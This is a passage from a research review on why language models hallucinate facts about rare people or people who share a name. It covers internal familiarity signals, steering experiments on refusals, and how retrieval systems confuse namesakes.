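Of the questions that a model first got wrong, the share where the error recurred under every variant fell from 36 to 4 per cent once the model could say it didn't know. The drop is encouraging, but a single "I don't know" response among the variants is enough to remove a question from that group, so a user who asks once might still get a confident wrong answer.

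The first row has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues treat one right answer as a sign that the model has the knowledge, but that answer could be a guess. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of guessing right each time, it will be right at least once in ten independent attempts about 65 per cent of the time. For the median question in this group, Llama gave the right answer on only 13 per cent of variants and Gemma on 17 per cent. Under the scheme with eight answers, most such facts would count as unknown.

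Errors that depend on wording are easier to fix than errors that recur. Seven methods based on a model's uncertainty corrected about 30 per cent of the wording-dependent errors they detected and 4 per cent of the recurring ones. Methods that add outside information corrected about 20 per cent of the recurring errors. The uncertainty-based methods also missed half of the recurring errors that models still made when allowed to say "I don't know".

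Even a recurring error doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. *HACK* first checked that models could answer a question consistently, then changed the prompt to provoke mistakes. The models' high-certainty mistakes were more consistent across prompts than their other mistakes. A strong competing association, such as one with a famous namesake, could explain this.

So a stable answer about a rare person can be true, fabricated, or true of someone else. This limits Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, in which a model abstains when two of its answers differ. In the earlier example of three people with one name, a clue gives the rarest person half the weight. The model names the famous person's birthplace 45 per cent of the time. Its guesses for the rarest person make up half its answers, but they are spread over many towns, each named at most 5 per cent of the time. Two independent answers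 will agree on the famous person's birthplace about 20 per cent of the time, and on some other town less than 3 per cent of the time. The check removes most of the scattered guesses, but nearly nine in ten of the answers that pass describe the wrong person.

A user can do somewhat better by also asking about the namesake. If a model gives Leeds as the birthplace of both the surveyor and the swimmer, both women may have been born there, but the answer about the surveyor needs checking before anyone relies on it.

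## Signals of familiarity inside the model

A model that has no information about a person and a model that has confused her with someone else can give the same wrong answer, but their hidden states may differ. Aijaz and colleagues' probe could predict from a model's hidden states, before the model wrote anything, whether it had learned a fact. Other researchers have looked for a familiarity signal, a pattern in the hidden states that differs between entities a model recognises and entities it does not. If models use such a signal to abstain, it matters whether the signal responds to a name or to stored facts about the person the user means.

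### How researchers look for a signal

The few thousand numbers in a hidden state can be treated as coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Directions in that space can correspond to properties of the text, such as whether its tone is positive. A probe finds such a direction from two groups of labelled examples, but it will use anything that distinguishes the groups. For example, a probe trained on the names of famous and invented people might only learn to recognise odd spellings.

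A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild each hidden state $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is a direction, $a_j$ is how strongly it is present, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises the network for rebuilding $x$ badly and for using many directions at once, so nearly every $a_j$ is zero for any given text. Researchers call each direction a feature and work out what it represents by looking at the texts where it is active, meaning $a_j$ is above zero.

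Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model is running,

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d,$$

and observe how the answer changes. A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, so a careful experiment also tries random directions.

### Wilson Brown, the invented player

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. These labels are approximate, since a model can guess attributes correctly or have learned facts that the questions didn't cover.

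The researchers then examined the hidden state at the last token of each name. They scored each feature by the share of known entities on which it was active, minus the share of unknown ones. A feature active on 90 per cent of known entities and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85. The features that scored well for all four kinds of entity were mostly in the middle layers. One was active on names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on unknown names, such as "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and "20 Angry Men". Features for unknown entities were also active more often on 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff, so they don't respond only to invented names.

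Steering with these features changed whether the model abstained. The chat version of the smaller Gemma model declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities when the researchers added the unknown-entity feature, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's parameters made refusals much rarer. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the researchers added the known-entity feature. The added vectors were about twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

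The features came from the base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat model. This suggests that later training teaches a model to abstain partly by connecting refusals to a signal that pretraining already produced.

The signal also affects recall. When a model answers this kind of question, its early layers gather the name into the hidden state at the name's last token. Attention in later layers then carries facts from there to where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that this attention is stronger for known names. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced it even for known entities, while adding the known-entity feature increased it. A model that fails to recognise a rare person might therefore have trouble recalling even the facts it has stored about her. This could explain some of the gap between storage and recall that Calderon and colleagues measured, although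 neither study tests the connection.

Asking the model about its own knowledge was less informative. When the researchers asked if it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it leaned towards "Yes", and steering changed this only slightly.

The basketball player Wilson Brown is invented, but an American vice admiral in the Second World War had the same name, and there must be many others. The question used the phrase "the player Wilson Brown", so the model read "player" before the name. The example therefore can't show whether the feature responded to the name alone or to the name combined with the profession.

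### Declining by default

Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku declines the question about Michael Batkin from the first section. The model writes "pickleball" when it continues a sentence about which sport Batkin plays, but when a user asks the same question in a chat, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

According to Anthropic, the model declines by default in a chat. Features that promote a refusal are active for almost any user request, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress the refusal. Batkin's name doesn't activate them, so the model declines.

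Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty. But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline to answer the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

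The mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. The known-entity features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer about him too.

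Models' answers also show the gap between recognising an entity and knowing a particular fact about it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compares questions that ask for an entity's name with questions that ask when it was founded. For the most obscure entities, models got 30 per cent of the names and 26 per cent of the years right, and the difference was larger for more prominent entities. The paper suggests that models learn a fact only if that fact itself is mentioned often enough. Wrong answers made up 37 to 47 per cent of replies about founding years, compared with less than 1 per cent for capital cities.

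In Karpathy's case, the model at least recognised the right man. When two people share a name, the model could recognise it because of the other person. If "Ruth Palmer" suppresses the refusal because so much text describes the swimmer, the model will also answer questions about the peat surveyor. Anthropic's account makes this plausible, but its examples don't include two people with the same name.

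### How closely the signal follows popularity

A familiarity signal that only separates Michael Jordan from Michael Batkin would help little with the many people in between. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tests for a finer-grained signal using 1,440 Polish names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Of these, 1,200 are real, divided into ten equal bands by page views on Polish Wikipedia, and 240 are invented. The twelve models tested come from four families. Bielik and PLLuM were trained largely for Polish, while Gemma 4 and Qwen3 are general multilingual models.

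Each model received a one-sentence question asking who or what the entity was. A probe then scored the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model answered. Brzezinka used AUROC to measure how well these scores separated real names from invented ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen real name scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the largest model in each family.

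| Model | Real against invented (AUROC) | Correlation with page views | Declined, real names | Declined, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.934 | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.903 | 0.28 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.871 | 0.09 | 44% | 62% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.859 | 0.11 | 0% | 0% |

All four model families separated real names from invented ones fairly well, but the scores rose clearly with popularity only in the Polish-adapted families. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the correlation with popularity in Qwen3 rose only from 0.08 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.11 at 14 billion.

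The best evidence that exposure matters comes from PLLuM, whose developers further trained existing models on Polish text. The extra training raised the correlation with page views from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. However, page views are only a proxy for popularity, and these views date from after the models were trained.

Bielik 11B's share of right answers rose from 6 per cent in the least viewed band of entities to 68 per cent in the most viewed. The familiarity score helped predict errors in both Bielik and Qwen3, even after Brzezinka accounted for page views and entity type.

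Familiarity is much easier to detect than reliable knowledge. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared famous, obscure and invented names in four Bielik models. Even in the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, a probe separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99. Yet that model had no famous athlete, out of 42, for whom it answered correctly in all five attempts, and the 11-billion-parameter model had only 19. Some answers failed because they hit a length limit, but under a more lenient standard the numbers were still only 6 and 33.

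That study also tried a measure that needs no labelled examples. If $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ in one layer, then

$$p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad \text{effective number of active units} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

One measure of how widely activity is spread across a model's units equals 100 when 100 units are equally active and the rest are silent. Recall might concentrate activity in fewer units than fabrication does. The better of this measure and a similar one separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.98, but neither measure reliably separated right from wrong answers about the famous athletes.

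### A signal that most of the models never act on

Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 never declined to answer in 1,600 responses each, though their hidden states separated real names from invented ones, so a model can have a familiarity signal and still never decline. Gemma 4 did decline, but not just because of familiarity. It declined 52 to 64 per cent of the time for real people, depending on their profession, and 3 per cent of the time for real cities. For about nine in ten of the real entities it answered about, its answers were usually wrong.

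To test whether familiarity could control these refusals, Brzezinka subtracted Gemma's average hidden state for obscure and invented athletes from its average for famous ones. The difference is a direction towards familiarity. Adding enough of it at one layer cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies instead. Subtracting it raised refusals about famous athletes from 24 to 100 per cent. Random directions of the same size never caused a refusal, and at these strengths they turned the output into nonsense.

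The experiment shows that this direction can control refusals, but not that Gemma normally uses it to decide whether to refuse. Brzezinka applied the push at every token, including those of the answer, and tested it on the same athletes used to calculate the direction. Pushing one way along a second direction, from a later layer, reduced refusals, but pushing the other way barely increased them. Recognising an entity and deciding to refuse may therefore be partly separate steps.

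### Signals for vaguer answers and ambiguous questions

When a name is unfamiliar, a model can sensibly give a vaguer answer instead of declining, as Ellinger and Groh propose. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) examined whether models have the information they would need to do this. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that cooperative speakers are as informative as they can be without saying more than they know. Someone who has barely heard of the cyclist Allan Peiper can call him an Australian or a cyclist instead of guessing his birthplace.

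Researchers gave Pythia models sentences to complete, such as one about where Peiper was born, then replaced the real names with invented ones. Probes could distinguish the real names from the invented ones, with an AUROC above 0.90 for models with more than 2 billion parameters. Other probes could predict, just before the completion, whether it would be specific or general. But the models overwhelmingly gave specific completions for both kinds of name.

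Next, the researchers compared the probabilities of wrong specific completions and true general ones, such as "his hometown". The smaller models gave the general completions higher probability, while the larger ones favored the specific ones, and longer descriptions of the person widened that gap. This is worrying for rare entities, because users often add a description to help the model identify the right person. However, the Pythia models are trained only to predict text, and encyclopedias rarely say that someone was born in his hometown. The result shows that pretraining alone doesn't teach a model to be vague when it lacks a fact, but chat models may behave differently.

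A model can also abstain because it can't tell which entity the user means. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared this reason with missing knowledge and harmful requests. For each reason, they wrote pairs of questions that differ only in the part that calls for abstention. In one pair, both questions ask when the film *Casino Royale* came out, but only one includes the year 2006, which is needed because more than one film has that title. Another pair replaces a real novel with an invented one. Averaging the difference in hidden states between paired questions gives a direction for each reason.

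Adding any of the three directions in the middle layers of Qwen3 4B made the model abstain more, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Adding the direction for ambiguity could also produce a useful question. Given a question about when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, the model gave a confident wrong date without steering. With steering, it responded with a question about which bill the user meant. But steering towards abstention also made the model decline more questions it should have answered.

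The three directions overlap a little. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, ambiguity and missing knowledge scored 0.16, and missing knowledge and harm scored 0.19. Even this small overlap can have side effects. When asked who played a film character who doesn't exist, the model first said it couldn't recall the character, but after Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named an invented actress.

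Ambiguous questions were harder to distinguish inside the model than harmful requests or questions involving missing knowledge. Itai and colleagues measured the ratio of the distance between each pair of groups to the spread within them. It reached 2.65 for harmful requests and 1.15 for missing knowledge, but showed no notable rise for ambiguity in the middle layers. A model may therefore have a weaker signal that several entities share a name than that a name is unknown, though this isn't certain, because the ambiguous questions differ from the clear ones by only a few words. The researchers also cite earlier work that found signs of ambiguity concentrated in very few neurons, which an average over the whole hidden state could miss.

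### A familiar name without facts

Some of the familiarity signal may come from the name itself. Brzezinka tested classifiers given only the spelling of the Polish names. The best one, which used short sequences of letters, reached an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.859 to 0.934 for the probes. The probes must therefore use something besides those letter patterns. But the gap doesn't measure knowledge, because the probes may also respond to how common the parts of a name are, which the study did not control for.

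Comparing famous people with obscure real ones avoids the problem of invented spellings. In the earlier study, Brzezinka used label-free measures to separate famous athletes from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00. The same measures separated obscure athletes from invented ones less well, at 0.70 to 0.82, which suggests that the artificial look of invented names has a limited effect. However, famous athletes have both familiar names and many stored facts, so this comparison can't separate the effect of name familiarity from that of stored knowledge either.

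Models sometimes treat made-up names as familiar. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific individual for 14 to 20 per cent of such names, though some may belong to real people, as any plausible personal name might. The models also reliably matched slightly misspelled names to the public figures they resembled. In Gemma 2, by contrast, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the feature for unknown entities.

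Srinivas and colleagues found that their probes did worst on sentences about where people were born or died. The invented names in those sentences were also the ones that appeared most often in Pythia's training text, which the researchers suggest made real and invented names harder to separate. If so, a probe has more trouble with an invented person whose name is already in use.

A familiarity signal may not flag a wrong answer that draws on real knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors made without knowledge of the subject from errors that rely on knowledge associated with it. In Llama models, detectors based on internal states identified the first kind with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the second with only 0.48 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Inventing a birthplace for an unknown surveyor resembles the first kind of error, while giving her the swimmer's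 birthplace resembles the second, because the model is recalling something it learned.

The Polish dataset can't show whether the probes detect a familiar name or knowledge of the entity it refers to. Brzezinka excluded Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the things that share a name, so each item is a single entity. But the dataset can still include people who have namesakes, and the study doesn't compare shared names with distinctive ones. The probes still worked when the question changed from Polish to English and the name stayed the same. This suggests that the signal doesn't depend much on the question's language, but we would expect the same result whether the probes detect the name or knowledge of the entity.

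### Separating the name from its bearer

A better test would separately vary how familiar the name is and how much the model knows about the entity it refers to. Rare aliases such as Jack Back, the David Guetta pseudonym from Nishida and colleagues' tests, make this possible. The table shows the results expected from a signal that tracks only the name's familiarity and from one that tracks only knowledge of the entity.

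| Question about | If the signal tracks the name | If the signal tracks knowledge of the bearer |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Palmer, the swimmer | High | High |
| Ruth Palmer, the peat surveyor | High | Low |
| David Guetta, called Jack Back | Low | High |
| An invented person with an unusual name | Low | Low |

The studies above mostly compare cases like the first and last rows, where both explanations predict the same result. Cases like the middle rows would distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could use Li and Shi's rule to decide which bearers of a name a model knows. Under that rule, a biography of the swimmer would not count as recognising the surveyor.

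The signal also depends on where researchers measure it. A language model reads from left to right, so in "Ruth Palmer, the peat surveyor", the hidden state at "Palmer" can't reflect the description that follows. If the words before the name are the same, that hidden state is identical for the surveyor and the swimmer. A test should therefore measure the signal at the end of the question or put the description before the name.

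Sakata and colleagues dealt with this by giving models each sentence twice and reading the hidden state at the second mention of the name. In Llama 2 7B, mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the start but clearly separate by layer 8. So models can distinguish entities that share a name when the context is clear. But the researchers left out entities with fewer than five mentions in their dataset, and a model could separate the surveyor from the swimmer just because the sentence is about peat, without having any facts about her.

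Steering could show why the surveyor seems familiar to the model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identifies neurons that respond to one entity. Reversing the effect of such a neuron in Qwen2.5 made the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity, but it still wrote fluently and recalled facts about other entities almost as well as before. If researchers found such neurons for the swimmer, they could suppress them and ask the model about the surveyor. If the model had been inventing a birthplace for her and now declined to answer, it had probably been treating her as familiar because of her namesake.

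## What changes when the model can search

A model that detects that it lacks a fact can only decline to answer unless it can search. With a search tool, it can find the obituary of Ruth Palmer, the peat surveyor, and take her birthplace from it, even if the obituary had no lasting effect on the model's parameters. Search is the most direct remedy for rarity, but a less certain one for shared names, because a search for "Ruth Palmer" will also find the swimmer.

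Retrieval has two steps. First, a program called a retriever ranks a large collection of texts by how well they fit the question. Then the language model reads the top few along with the question and writes an answer. Either step can lead to the wrong Ruth Palmer. The retriever might rank the obituary fortieth, behind 39 pages about swimming, so the model never receives it. Or the model might receive the obituary and two pages about the swimmer, and copy the birthplace from the wrong page. A better retriever would fix only the first error, although the user reads "Leeds" in both cases.

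### Matching words and comparing summaries

The older kind of retriever matches words. A passage earns points for every word it shares with the question, and rare words earn more than common ones. In the simplest version, the weight of a word is

$$\ln\frac{N}{n},$$

where $N$ is the number of passages in the collection and $n$ is the number that contain the word. Suppose a collection has a million passages, of which 10,000 contain "born", 2,000 contain "Palmer" and 500 contain "peat". The weights are then 4.6, 6.2 and 7.6. An obituary with all three words scores 18.4, while a profile of the swimmer that has only the first two scores 10.8. But if the obituary says "bogs" and never "peat", the two pages tie. Simple word matching also gives credit for repetition, so a long profile that repeats "Palmer" 30 times would then win. BM25, a widely used version, adjusts for the length of each passage.

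Dense retrieval uses one neural network to turn the question $q$ into a list of numbers, called a vector, and another to do the same for each passage $p$. The score $f(q,p)$ measures how similar the two vectors are. The retriever can match "peat" with "bogs" because training gives related words similar vectors.

Developers train the two networks on questions that each come with one right passage $p^+$ and several wrong ones $p_j^-$. The training penalty is

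$$-\ln\frac{e^{f(q,p^+)}}{e^{f(q,p^+)}+\sum_j e^{f(q,p_j^-)}},$$

which falls as the right passage's score rises above the others. The wrong passages matter a great deal here. If none of them is about another person called Palmer, the retriever can do well in training without learning to tell one Palmer from another.

Most systems also cut documents into short passages before ranking them, which can separate a fact from the name it belongs to. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer called the Philippines only "the country", and the retriever missed it. An obituary usually names its subject at the top and then uses a pronoun, so the passage with the surveyor's birthplace may not contain her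 name.

### Searching only for unpopular subjects

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA to test how much retrieval helps with rare entities. The dataset, which the LMEnt researchers also used, has about 14,000 questions of 16 kinds from Wikidata, such as who directed a film or where someone was born. Mallen and colleagues measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

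Without documents, larger models did little better on questions about the 4,000 least popular subjects. GPT-Neo with 6 billion parameters answered 15 per cent correctly, and the much larger GPT-3 answered 19 per cent. But a model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on these questions when it received one paragraph from Wikipedia and GPT-3 received none.

The same single paragraph did not always help GPT-3. Across all of PopQA, it corrected 17 per cent of the answers and spoiled 10 per cent, for a net gain of 7 percentage points. Mallen and colleagues also report how often the paragraph contained the right answer in each case, from which one can work out how GPT-3 responded to good and bad paragraphs:

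| The retrieved paragraph | Right without it | Right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the right answer | 51% | 84% |
| Doesn't contain it | 22% | 10% |

When given a useless paragraph, GPT-3 therefore got wrong about half of the questions it would otherwise have answered correctly. GPT-3 is an old model, but this is why searching every time isn't obviously the best policy.

Mallen and colleagues proposed searching only when the subject is unpopular. For each kind of question, they chose the page-view threshold that gave the best accuracy on practice questions. The system searched when a subject fell below the threshold and otherwise answered from memory. The best version got 46.5 per cent of PopQA right, 5.3 points more than any method that treated all questions alike, and the approach roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3. Small models gained little from the rule because they needed documents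 for nearly every question.

This rule needs the page views of the right entity, so when a name is shared, the system must already have identified which entity the user means. PopQA supplies that information by linking each question to one Wikidata entry. A deployed system that looked up "Ruth Palmer" would probably find the swimmer's page, classify the subject as popular and answer the question about the surveyor from memory. Current chatbots don't need to consult page views, but a model that searches only when a name seems unfamiliar could make the same mistake.

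PopQA is good evidence that retrieval helps with rare entities, but it hardly tests how well retrieval handles shared names. *KARLA* (2026), which describes a system that looks up facts in a structured database, notes that PopQA replaces ambiguous names with full Wikipedia titles. When the researchers gave KARLA a much simpler way to identify entities, its accuracy on PopQA changed by only about one percentage point, though they expect a larger effect in real use. Some ambiguity remains, as *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found in a review of retrieval failures on PopQA and a similar dataset. One question asks who created "Finale", which could be an album or a song, and only one answer is accepted.

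### Rare names and shared names need different retrievers

*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntityQuestions, a dataset of simple questions about entities that range from famous to obscure. It uses links between Wikipedia pages to estimate how common each entity is. Dense retrieval was replacing word matching at the time, but it did worse on these questions. Mallen and colleagues later found the same pattern for PopQA's least popular subjects.

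Word matching may be the safer choice for an obscure subject with a rare name, because few other passages contain that name. It loses much of this advantage when the subject shares its name with other things.

*Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) tests retrievers on 7,330 sets of entities that share a name, called AmbER sets. Each set has questions about the best-known entity and at least one lesser-known entity, and each question asks about something that should fit only one of them. One set contains two people called Abe Lincoln, the US president and a jazz trombonist. When asked which instrument Abe Lincoln plays, one retriever ranked the president's page first and the musician's sixth.

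The table gives results for questions about people. The first two columns of figures show how often the right page came first, and the last two show how often a namesake's page ranked above it.

| Retriever | Right page first, best-known bearer | Right page first, lesser-known bearer | Namesake above right page, best-known bearer | Namesake above right page, lesser-known bearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
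| TF-IDF (word matching) | 28.2% | 7.3% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR (dense) | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK (links names to entities) | 40.5% | 24.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg (links names to entities) | 77.1% | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

Word matching and dense retrieval were almost equally bad at putting a lesser-known person's page first, but they made different mistakes. Word matching usually ranked the wrong person with the same name higher. The dense retriever more often put other pages first, including pages about people with different names. Chen and colleagues suggest that famous people's longer pages may contain more matching words. BM25 adjusts for page length, which might reduce that effect, so the 76.1 per cent figure may not apply to it.

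The questions were specific enough to answer. Seven people chose among three pages for each question in a sample. On questions about people, they picked the right page every time, while the best retriever scored 79.6 per cent.

In these older systems, most of the advantage of fame came from the retrieval step and disappeared once a model had the right page. On questions about films, songs and other things, a model that received the right page scored 85.1 for the best-known bearer of a name and 81.8 for the others, on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with the right answer. When it received 20 pages from the dense retriever instead, the scores fell to 31.3 and 20.4.

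### Rare names that dense retrievers miss

Dense retrievers have improved a lot since 2021, but mostly on subjects people look up often. Zhang and colleagues divided PopQA into three bands by popularity and checked whether any of the top ten retrieved passages contained the right answer.

| Retriever | Rarest subjects | Middle band | Popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
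| Contriever (dense) | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed (newer, dense) | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| RPDR (Contriever, retrained) | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

On the rarest subjects in EntityQuestions, the gap had almost closed, with 48.3 per cent for BM25 and 48.4 per cent for NV-Embed.

In one of the failures, the question was where Pope John XIX was born. The answer is Rome, but Contriever's first result was a page about John X of Antioch, a living patriarch born in Latakia, Syria. Zhang and colleagues found that dense retrievers often match such names mainly on the common word "John". No other pope is called John XIX, but the name becomes generic in practice if the retriever ignores "XIX", and "Ruth Palmer" has even less to distinguish it.

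More training on rare names largely fixed this. The researchers generated questions about unpopular subjects and used Contriever to turn them into vectors. They trained a second model to reconstruct the text from the vectors and kept the questions it could reconstruct, expecting these to be easier to learn. Retraining Contriever on the selected questions raised its success rate on PopQA's rarest subjects from 52.3 to 74.5 per cent. Retraining it on a random selection of the same size raised the rate to 66.8 per cent, so most of the gain came from training on rare names.

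The retrained retriever still did badly on names with unusual letters or structure, such as the surname Noskó. These made up 72 per cent of the failures the researchers reviewed. They got the best results, 79.1 per cent, by training a classifier to choose between word matching and the retrained retriever for each question.

The success measure is lenient because it requires only that the answer appear somewhere in the ten passages. If the answer to a question about John XIX is Rome, a page about a different pope who lived there would count as a success. This leniency matters more for shared names, because a passage can contain the right words but describe the wrong person.

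Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, investigated whether dense retrievers consistently miss the same entities. They sampled entities from Wikidata and used related entities as queries. A church called St Martin's, for example, should come up in a search for Romanesque architecture. For each query, they mixed the target with 799 unrelated entities and checked whether it ranked in the top 50. An entity's score is the share of its queries that found it:

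$$\text{RPS}_{50}(x) = \frac{1}{|T_x|}\sum_{t \in T_x} \text{Hit}_{50}(x,t)$$

$T_x$ is the set of entities related to $x$, and $\text{Hit}_{50}$ is 1 if $x$ ranks in the top 50 and 0 otherwise. Random ranking would score 50/800, or about 0.06, and Contriever averaged only about 0.11. Other retrievers did better, but all had blind spots. A simple model could predict an entity's score from its vector. Its predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.64 to 0.78 across eight retrievers, which suggests that the misses are systematic.

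The queries were entities described in encyclopedia paragraphs, not questions people had typed, so the score of 0.11 isn't the success rate of an ordinary search. The experiment also doesn't test shared names, because Taghavi and colleagues included the paragraphs partly to avoid confusion between the many churches called St Martin's. It does suggest that a retriever could miss the peat surveyor even if nobody else had her name.

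Taghavi and colleagues reduced the problem by adding short descriptions of hard-to-find entities to the documents that mention them. This raised a standard score for the quality of the top ten results by 4.5 points on average. Starting each passage from the obituary with a line such as "Ruth Palmer, Irish peat surveyor" might help similarly, and would also supply the name that the later passages lack.

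### One biography from several lives

A model can still give the wrong answer when it has the right passage. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on questions about PopQA's rarest subjects. It answered 22.7 per cent correctly from memory and 41.4 per cent with the retrained retriever, although the top ten passages contained the right answer for 74.5 per cent of the questions.

Shared names make this step harder. Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia pages that list people with the same name. Each name was shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, a dense retriever found five 100-word passages, which described about 2.2 people with that name on average. Chiang and Lee then asked five models to write a biography from the passages, with citations.

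They needed a new way to grade the results. The usual score, FActScore, splits a text $y$ into a list of small facts, $A_y$, and calculates the share that a reference source $C$ supports:

$$\text{FS}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. When $C$ is the whole of Wikipedia, a fact counts as supported if it is true of anyone with the name. The biography reduces to three facts: Dick Hanley was a swimmer, he was born in 1936, and he died in 1970. The swimmer's page supports the first two and the football man's page the third, so the score is 3/3, or 100 per cent.

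Chiang and Lee's corrected score, D-FActScore, first sorts the facts into groups $A_{y,i}$. Facts belong to the same group if a reader who knew nothing else would take them to be about the same person. The grader then finds the real person who best fits each group and checks the group only against that person's page, $C_i^*$:

$$\text{D-FS}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{i}\sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C_i^*]$$

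All three facts about Hanley seem to describe one man, and the swimmer fits best. The swimmer's page doesn't support the death in 1970, so the corrected score is 67 per cent. The biography of John Hemming that gave the historian a physics degree combined facts about three people. Its score fell from 100 to 71 per cent.

Human graders applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

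| Model | Ordinary score | Corrected score | People a reader would see | People the facts came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

Llama's corrected score was 16.4 points lower than its ordinary score. It had copied sentences accurately from the passages but combined facts about an average of 1.7 people as if they were about one person. It was more accurate than Tulu on the ordinary score but less accurate on the corrected one. ChatGPT mostly kept the people separate. A larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, scored almost the same as the smaller one under automatic grading.

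Lee and colleagues gave models documents about different people who shared a name, such as Michael Jordan, and also found that the models often merged those people. Both tests use Wikipedia, where many titles include a label such as "(swimmer)". Chiang and Lee left these labels in the passages, which gave the models help that an ordinary web page or a scanned report may not provide.

The corrected score detects blends but not substitutions. It measures the text against the real person who best fits it, regardless of whom the user meant, so a flawless biography of the swimmer would score 100 per cent. That's reasonable when the request gives only a name. For a question about the peat surveyor, a grader would have to specify the right person before scoring.

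Chiang and Lee also found that when the passages covered several people but the biography described only one, the models chose the person with the most page views in 45 to 55 per cent of cases, about what choosing at random between two people would give. Models without documents, by contrast, tend to default to the best-known person with the name. Together with Chen and colleagues' results, this suggests that retrieval moves much of fame's influence from the model's memory to the ranking of search results. If so, getting the surveyor's obituary into the top five results should help a great deal, even if the swimmer's page is there too.

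### Questions with up to eight right answers

*Who's Who* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models give every answer when documents describe several people with the same name. Its test, WhoQA, has 5,152 questions, each with two to eight different answers. For example, one question is about George Washington's occupation, and the documents cover the US president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist.

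The researchers first gave the models one person's passage at a time. Then they supplied the passages about everyone with the same name together. Finally, they added a warning and examples of how to handle conflicting answers. In the last two conditions, a reply counted as correct only if it included every answer.

| Model | One passage at a time | All passages | All passages, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
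| Llama 3 70B | 97.8% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9% | 28.2% | 66.8% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 91.8% | 12.7% | 34.4% |

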